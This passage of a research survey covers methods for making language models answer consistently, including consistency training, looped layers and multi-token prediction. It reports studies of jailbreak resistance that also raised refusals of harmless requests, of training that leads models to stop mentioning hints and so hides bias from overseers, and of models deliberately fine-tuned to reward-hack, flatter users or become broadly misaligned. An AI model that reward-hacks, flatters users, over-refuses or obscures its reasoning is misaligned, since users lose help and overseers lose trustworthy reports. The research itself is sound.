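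The two methods changed Gemma 3 4B differently. Output matching made the activations for the two prompts less alike, and activation matching barely raised the probability of the plain prompt's answer. So a model can learn to give matching answers without processing the prompts in the same way, and matching answers are not evidence of a shared internal mechanism.

Training can also make a model ignore too much, so that it refuses more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one test, output matching cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it also cut the share the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1%. Activation matching changed both rates less, to 52.2% and 95.2%.

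### Models that stop mentioning the hint

The answer to a plain prompt never mentions a hint, so output matching also trains the model not to mention one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that this can hide a remaining bias. They trained two open models to ignore an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on difficult exam questions with six kinds of hint. Among questions where adding the hint switched the answer to the suggested option, the models mentioned the hint much less often after output matching, which would leave someone checking their reasoning for bias with less evidence.

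Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model picks the suggested option. Suppose it does so 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. Each sampled answer to the prompt with the hint then gets the reward

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is 0.40, p₀ is 0.05, and T is 1 if the answer picks the suggested option and 0 if not. Picking it earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other choice earns 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and the models mostly went on mentioning it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which mentioned the kind of hint used in training less often than before.

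This method needs far more computation per question, because it estimates the rates from 128 samples of each prompt. The results are also noisy. The models answered fewer than one in five exam questions correctly even without hints, so some of the switches to the suggested option must have happened by chance.

### When no wording is the plain one

For hints, the prompt without the hint provides a natural target. Paraphrases have no such target, so Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use a majority vote. They put each question to a model in 4 to 15 wordings and train it to give the majority answer to all of them. They also pull the probabilities for the less confident wordings towards those for the wordings that most clearly favour the majority answer. They skip questions where no answer wins more than half the votes.

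Across 11 data sets, agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6%, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9%. An earlier method that pulled all the wordings, including the bad ones, towards their average slightly reduced agreement. Voting works better because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. But when most wordings lead to the same wrong answer, voting trains the model to give that answer every time.

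### Penalties for breaking a rule

Consistency training can also enforce logical rules. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tunes a model with a loss that grows with the probability the model gives to combinations of answers that break a rule. For the rule that a golden retriever is a mammal if it is a dog, with p and q as the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal", the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the rule holds:

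loss = −ln(1 − p(1 − q))

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the loss is 0.60. Raising q to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. Lowering p to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.05, so training can lower the loss more by teaching the model that a golden retriever is not a dog. To prevent this, the method adds known facts to the rules. Adding the fact that a golden retriever is a dog changes the loss to −ln(pq), which starts at 0.80. Raising q to 0.9 now reduces the loss to 0.21, while lowering p to 0.1 increases it to 3.00.

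The loss comes from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), which showed that it gives logically equivalent rules the same penalty. Adding "If it is not a mammal, it is not a dog" to "If it is a dog, it is a mammal" therefore doesn't change the calculation. This is a property of the loss, and a model trained with it could still answer incorrectly when a question uses the "not a mammal" form.

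A model can also generate its own training data by drawing conclusions from statements it already treats as true. Pres and colleagues cite one such method, Deductive Closure Training (Akyürek and colleagues, 2024), and compare it to finding the consistent set of answers closest to the model's current ones, then training the model towards that set. A solver such as BeliefBank's makes a similar selection, but only after the model has answered.

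### Giving the model a diagram

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested how well models recognise that two sets of rules are equivalent. They rewrote the rules in logic problems, for example turning "if A then B" into "not A, or B". OpenAI's o3 and two other models, all now old, changed their answers on 21% to 38% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the same problem twice. Explaining the rules of equivalence in the prompt made little difference.

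Their remedy, LoGIST, converts each problem into a decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For the statement "(A or B) and C", the first question is whether A is true. If it is, the next question is about C. If not, a question about B comes first. Fixing the order of the questions and merging duplicate parts ensures that equivalent statements always produce the same chart. LoGIST also changes the architecture by adding a small separate network that turns the chart into a vector, and extra attention steps inside the language model that let it draw on that vector as it reasons.

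The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems containing only "if … then" rules, then measured how often its answers changed when they rewrote the rules of new problems. They compared supervised training on worked solutions with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that reward good answers.

| Training | "Not A, or B", ordinary | "Not A, or B", LoGIST | Mixed rewrites, ordinary | Mixed rewrites, LoGIST |
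|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 25.7% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| PPO | 31.5% | 15.3% | 30.6% | 13.9% |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 19.9% | 37.1% | 16.6% |

The gains are largest under reinforcement learning partly because ordinary reinforcement learning left the model less consistent than supervised training did. On "not A, or B", GRPO with LoGIST was no more consistent than supervised training with LoGIST.

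Accuracy improved much less. Under GRPO, LoGIST raised it from 70.2% to 73.0% on the original problems and from 60.8% to 65.4% on the "not A, or B" versions. The answers differed on only 19.9% of the problems, so the model must have got at least a fifth of all problems wrong in both forms.

The model needed the extra components to benefit from the diagram. When the researchers instead described the diagram in the prompt, under supervised training, inconsistency on mixed rewrites rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. However, the program that builds the diagram already treats equivalent rules as the same, so some of the consistency comes from that program rather than from what the language model learned.

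### Whether the gains carry over

The model trained with LoGIST improved on rewritten forms of the rules, none of which it had seen during training. It also did slightly better on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, where accuracy under GRPO rose from 62.1% to 65.0% after training on FOLIO's own problems. Hejabi and colleagues trained models on one data set and tested them on others. Agreement between wordings rose in 64 of 80 such tests, and also rose for wordings left out of training.

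Training to resist hints was less reliable. Imran and colleagues trained on one kind of hint and tested five others. For Llama 3.1 8B, output matching and rate matching reduced switching on the new hints about equally. For GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching still helped on average, but output matching did not. Output matching made the model much more likely to stick to a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own earlier reply. This was the only hint that spanned more than one turn.

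All these tests compare answers to different versions of one question. They do not show whether training on paraphrases would make a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, or make its forecasts in separate conversations consistent with each other. Pres and colleagues hope that broad consistency training would teach models to respect such relations in general, much as training on many instructions teaches them to follow new ones, but this has not been established.

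### Agreement is not correctness

A consistently wrong model satisfies a consistency objective as well as a correct one. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and for their jailbreak experiments they kept only harmful requests that the model refused without a jailbreak.

Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model starts out with a fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, into 108 misbehaving versions. Some were trained in reward hacking, or exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it. Others gave risky financial advice and became misaligned more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A third group judged restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance. A fourth group, the sycophantic models, learned from about 20 examples in which a user proposed the correct greatest common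 divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. These models then confirmed wrong answers too.

The researchers applied seven consistency methods to these models. Two were output matching and activation matching. The other five trained the model on new answers it had written itself, such as the most confident of three samples, answers that agreed across formats, or revised first drafts.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Average change, output matching | Average change, activation matching |
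|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Judging by ambiance | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The large falls in reward hacking in the last two columns are weak evidence of better behaviour. After output matching and activation matching, the models averaged 26% and 28% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may be unable to exploit a scoring system.

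The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict the findings of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier models usually answered plain prompts well, whereas theirs were already sycophantic and so produced bad targets. This may be only part of the reason. In their example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. In the other prompt, a user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. A good reply would correct the user, so the two prompts need different replies.

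### When choosing the best answer makes a fault worse

Several of the methods sample a few answers and keep the one that scores highest on some measure, such as the model's own confidence. Africa and Mani prove that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and less common if they are less likely to.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and half a high one, and that 20% of the low-scoring answers and 40% of the high-scoring ones flatter the user. A random answer is flattering 30% of the time. If the method keeps the best of three, it ends up with a low-scoring answer only when all three are low, which happens one time in eight. The rate of flattery becomes

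1/8 × 20% + 7/8 × 40% = 37.5%

If the two percentages were swapped, the figure would fall to 22.5%. If the score were unrelated to flattery, the figure would stay at 30%, however many answers the method sampled.

In the experiments, scores usually had little connection with the faults. The rate of misbehaviour mostly differed by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. Sampling only one answer, which leaves nothing to select from, reduced reward hacking about as much as sampling several. Selection therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

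Africa and Mani attribute much of the effect to retraining on the model's own outputs. To test this, they had models write one answer to each prompt, always picking the most probable token, then trained them on these answers without any selection or check for agreement. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with most of the consistency methods. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, while four of the five methods that select, revise or score answers raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. This suggests those extra steps make sycophancy worse, although only one of the four differences was statistically significant.

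The researchers suspect that retraining weakens faults that take many forms and preserves those that are already stable. Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) is a simple habit that applies to almost any question, whereas ways of cheating on a task (reward hacking) differ from one task to the next. As evidence, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

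Ordinary post-training partly protected against the problem. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but did not rise in the version already trained as an assistant. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards. The second test should use a model of the intended size, because the effect on reward hacking reversed in the largest models. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points, perhaps because larger models cheat more uniformly.

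## Changing the network or its training objective

Consistency training rewards matching answers, but the network can still produce them through separate computations. A developer can also change how the network works, or what it learns to predict, so that it uses one stored fact or internal state to answer many questions. Researchers have tried running the same layers repeatedly, training networks to predict further ahead or to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text, and penalizing irregular activations.

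### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer can fail to combine two facts because it stores the second one only in early layers, which have already run by the time it has worked out the first. A looped transformer applies one stack of layers several times:

h_{r+1} = f(h_r)

Here h_r is the activations after r passes through the stack f, which uses the same weights each time. If the first pass identifies Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein*, the second can retrieve her birthplace in the early layers, so the network needs only one copy of her birthplace.

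Zhang and colleagues had already found that a second pass helps with such questions. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea with 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in combination during training. A four-layer stack run twice learned to combine those 5% with one another. Learning took about 7,000 rounds through the training data with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice, but its accuracy on these combinations stayed at zero. The researchers could read the intermediate entity from its activations only from about the seventh layer, too late for the model to look up the second fact.

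Extra passes also helped with longer chains. A network trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of 19 when run for more passes. With too many passes it got worse again, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues had redesigned the test data to rule out a shortcut they found in an earlier version, where the last few links were often enough to guess the answer. The network had learned to use this shortcut, which made it seem to succeed on chains of 80 facts.

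Sharing layers does not always fully solve the problem. According to *DiscoLoop* (2026), the intermediate entity is often readable after the first pass, but in a different form from the one the network uses when the entity's name is in the input. The second pass may then fail to look up facts about it. Replacing that form with the usual one nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations without further training.

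### Looped language models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, applied the design to the Ouro language models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on 7.7 trillion tokens, with up to four passes per token. On most benchmarks, the Ouro models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Other developers had trained the ordinary models, so the researchers also trained their own small networks to find the source of the advantage.

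Networks with 1 to 40 million parameters memorized invented biographies, storing about two bits per parameter with or without looping. Looping did help them combine what they had learned. One task was to evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + c and give the remainder after dividing by 23, without writing intermediate steps.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
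| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping layers always improved accuracy over ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but the results were mixed against ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. Three layers run four times were more accurate than twelve ordinary layers at all three lengths. Six layers run twice were about as accurate as the twelve ordinary layers at two lengths and less accurate at the third.

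In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) studied what the later passes do in Ouro itself. Their prompts described which of four people had which box and which colour was in each box, then asked, for example, what colour was in Bob's box. After one pass, the smaller model ranked the right colour first 58.3% of the time and the larger one 65.3%. After three passes, the figures were 93.8% and 99.5%. Accuracy on questions that needed only one of the facts was at least 95.5% from the first pass, so most of the improvement was in combining facts.

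Attention uses a vector called a query to select which earlier words to use. The researchers copied the queries at the end of the prompt from the third pass into the first. Of the early mistakes that later passes would have fixed, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different prompt corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours. When the copied queries came from a scene in which Bob had a different box, the models most often gave the colour of that box in the current scene (45% and 48%). The later passes therefore seem to work partly by specifying which box to look up.

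The effect was smaller on natural questions and appeared only in the larger model. The prompt contained all the facts, so the experiment does not show that Ouro combines facts stored in its weights. Ouro after one pass is also not a fair stand-in for an ordinary transformer, because training spread its work over several passes.

Looping can also add inconsistency. Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro 1.4B whether pairs of questions meant the same thing and recorded its yes-or-no answer after each pass. The second and fourth passes agreed on only 36.1% of 1,000 pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that the later passes help determine the answer instead of justifying a decision already made. But Ouro can also save computation by stopping early on easy inputs, so two wordings of a question could get different answers just because the model stopped after different numbers of passes.

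### What looping costs

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) estimates that four passes roughly quadruple the computation per token in the repeated layers. They also require four sets of stored attention states. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could discard all but the last pass's set for the text it generates. Doing so lowered its score by less than 0.1 points on a school mathematics test and by 2 points on a harder one. Running Ouro beyond the four passes used in training did not help. The smaller model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 67.5% after four passes to 64.5% after eight, and the larger reasoning model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 50.3% to 24.3%.

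If a developer has a fixed amount of computation for training, the alternative to looping is a network with more distinct layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared the two over 116 training runs. They counted a looped network's effective parameters as

N_effective = N_once + r^φ · N_looped

where r is the number of passes, N_looped is the number of weights in the repeated layers, and N_once is the number in the rest. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one. If it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, so four passes make the repeated weights worth about 1.9 times as much (4^0.46) but cost four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion. Adding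 parallel channels between passes raised φ to 0.65, which makes four passes worth about 2.5.

Looping is more useful when memory is the limit. *Parcae* (2026) compared models with the same number of weights and the same computation, and found that training worked best when extra computation went to both more passes and more data, rather than to data alone. Predicting text and combining facts are also different abilities. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning. This fits the small experiments, in which looping helped models use facts but not store them. If Fortune's report about GPT-6 Astra is correct, a frontier model already uses looping, but Astra's success on multi-step questions does not show how much looping contributed.

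### Forecasting further ahead

Two routes to the same intersection allow the same continuations, but next-token training does little to make a network represent them alike. Each representation only has to give the right next turn, and for later turns the network can look back over the whole route through attention. Ideally, the network would compress each route into a belief state, a summary that contains everything the route implies about the future:

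P(future | history) = P(future | state)

Two routes with the same future could then share one state.

Multi-token prediction encourages this by making the network predict several tokens from its state at one position:

loss = −Σ ln P(token k steps ahead | h), for k = 1 to K

For each distance k, a small extra component transforms the state h before predicting the token k steps ahead. Developers remove these components after training. If the same token comes three steps after two different histories, training adjusts both states so that the same component predicts that token from each, which tends to make the states more similar. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (April 2026) derives this effect under the simplifying assumption that the network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights.

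The same pressure can merge things that should stay separate. In a small example, a model saw only the paths A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also taught it a connection from A to D that did not exist. The same problem appeared in larger tests on random networks of 100 points, where the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% with next-token training to 98.5% with four-token training. If the model sampled its moves from these probabilities, its chance of making 20 moves without an illegal one would fall from 90% to 74%.

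The paper's remedy, latent semantic enhancement, gives the network information about the steps in between. Besides predicting the later token, the network has to predict the internal state it will have when it gets there:

extra loss = ‖predicted later state − actual later state‖²

The actual state reflects the true moves along the way, so a prediction that skips an illegal step is less likely to match it. A second term keeps the predicted state close to the network's code for the target token, which prevents all the states from becoming nearly identical. With both terms, the probability of legal moves rose to 99.0%, which would make 82% of 20-move routes legal.

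The paper also reports on 12-layer transformers trained on shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. Compression here compares two routes that reach the same place and have the same destination. It is the share of continuations of one route that the network also allows after the other. The detour test replaced 1% of turns with other legal ones.

| Training | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Trips completed with detours |
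|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Four tokens and later states | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens and later states | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |
| True map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The new objective changed the internal states more than the behaviour. The similarity between states for two routes to the same place rose from 0.69 to 0.85, but compression stayed far below 1. Distinction precision fell, which suggests the network became worse at telling different situations apart. Changing the data seems to matter much more. In the original taxi study, training on random walks instead of shortest routes greatly improved both compression and distinction.

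Predicting four tokens added 4.5% more parameters and slowed training by 17%, and also predicting the later states added almost nothing to either. Training a model to look further ahead can also make its next step worse. When half of the start-and-destination pairs were missing from training, the share of successful trips on a random network was 91.8% with next-token training, 87.7% with four-token training, and 87.8% when the model also predicted later states. On a street-like network, the shares were 96.2%, 95.7% and 97.2%, respectively.

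### Predicting the next internal state

Next-latent prediction applies the idea one step at a time. The network has to predict its own next state from its current state and the next token. It cannot use the earlier text for this prediction, so each state must contain whatever information from that text later states need. Keeping details that do not affect the future makes the task harder, because the network has to predict them too. This favours one state for equivalent histories but does not guarantee it, since a network could still keep two codes for the same intersection from one step to the next.

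Beckmann and colleagues found the clearest street map in a network that learned this way, but it learned from random walks, which already produce a good map. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the objective could make up for poor data.

A belief-state transformer reaches a similar goal by reading a text from both ends. One part of the network summarizes the beginning and another summarizes the end. The network then uses both summaries to predict the word after the beginning and the word before the end. The summary of the beginning has to work with many possible endings, so it must keep more information than predicting the next word requires.

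### Hiding words anywhere in a text

A model trained to predict text from left to right may learn to name a celebrity's mother but not to name the celebrity when given the mother. A diffusion language model instead learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The share of hidden words varies from almost none to almost all. The model writes by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

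This gives the model practice in both directions. Suppose that each name in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" counts as one word and that training hides each word with probability m. The chance that his name is hidden and hers is visible is m(1 − m). If m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average is

1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

About one reading in six trains the model to predict his name from hers, and another one in six trains it to predict hers from his. Under next-token training, every reading trains the model to predict her name from his, and none trains the reverse. Diffusion training therefore covers both directions, but each reading provides less training in the forward direction.

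Filling in a blank at the start of that sentence is still a different task from answering a question that begins with Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results with masked training of Gemma 3 4B, which uses the same principle, suggest that practice on the first task partly carries over to the second, but that the network still stores a fact separately for each direction.

Golovneva and colleagues kept next-token training but also trained the network on a copy of each text with the word order reversed and names left intact. With the same total computation, their models did much better than ordinary models on reversed facts. These models can still store and reuse the internal states of earlier words, because later words never change those states. This is the main advantage of writing from left to right. In a diffusion model, each newly filled blank can change the states of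 all the other words, so the model has to recompute them, although it can fill several blanks at once.

### Training a network to be compressible

Kumar and colleagues suspected that orderly networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. In November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues proposed a way to encourage order while still using gradient descent. They train a second network, a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the main one. The UFO is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer.

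For the Picbreeder butterfly, the input to one version of the organizer is the pattern of a single hidden unit over all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, and the narrow layer holds just two numbers. The organizer can therefore reconstruct only patterns from a fairly simple family. The main network learns to reduce

loss = task error + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure and starts at zero, so that the network can begin to learn the picture first. The researchers rescale every pattern to the same average and spread, because the network could otherwise reduce the reconstruction error just by shrinking its activations. They also update the organizer only on the parts it already reconstructs best, a quarter of the pixels in this case. If it learned from all of them, it might adapt to the irregular patterns instead of pushing the main network to remove them.

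With the organizer, the network still drew the butterfly, although the small body was slightly less accurate. Its hidden units were symmetric more often than those of a network trained without one, and many showed nearly the same regular pattern. In another version, many units showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the researchers compared the patterns by eye.

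The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 (97 × 96) problems in division modulo 97. They counted the training steps until it solved at least 99% of the rest, and took the median of eight runs. All the runs used weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small and is known to speed up grokking.

| What the organizer compresses | Median steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
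| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 | 1 |
| One hidden unit over many problems | 48,000 | 2.0 |
| One attention link over many problems | 8,000 | 12.3 |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 3.2 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 7.5 |

One run without an organizer took about 79,000 steps, but the 12-fold speed-up compares medians, which limits that run's effect. The fastest version needs a separate input for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 sums but not for language. The 7.5-fold gain is therefore more relevant to larger models.

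Some of the benefit comes from having any narrow constraint, since an organizer with fixed random weights cut the median to 33,000 steps in one version. The fastest version took 8,000 steps when its organizer learned selectively and 38,000 when it learned from every pattern, which supports selective updating. Without weight decay, the ordinary network needed a median of 1,255,000 steps and the fastest organizer version 11,000, but two of the organizer version's eight runs had still not generalized after four million steps. Each step also takes more computation because the developer has to train two networks.

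These experiments show that encouraging regular activations can help a network find a general rule sooner. The final network may be no more consistent, since an ordinary network also solves almost all the division problems in the end. Sheppard and colleagues tested only small networks and left large language models to later work. They expect the method to help most on subjects with little training data.

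### The four changes compared

| Change | Inconsistency it targets | Result | Largest model in these tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | Known facts that the model fails to combine | Better composition at equal parameters, mixed results at equal computation | 2.6 billion parameters | About four times the computation per token with four passes |
| Forecasting later tokens or states | Different treatment of equivalent histories | More similar internal states, small gains on map tests | 12-layer transformer | 17% slower training with four tokens |
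| Hiding words anywhere | Facts that work in one direction | Reversed recall up from near zero to 45%, apparently through separate entries | 4 billion parameters | Less forward practice per reading, more recomputation when writing |
| Unified factored organizers | Fragmented internal patterns | General rule found 2 to 12 times sooner | 2-layer transformer | A second network to train |
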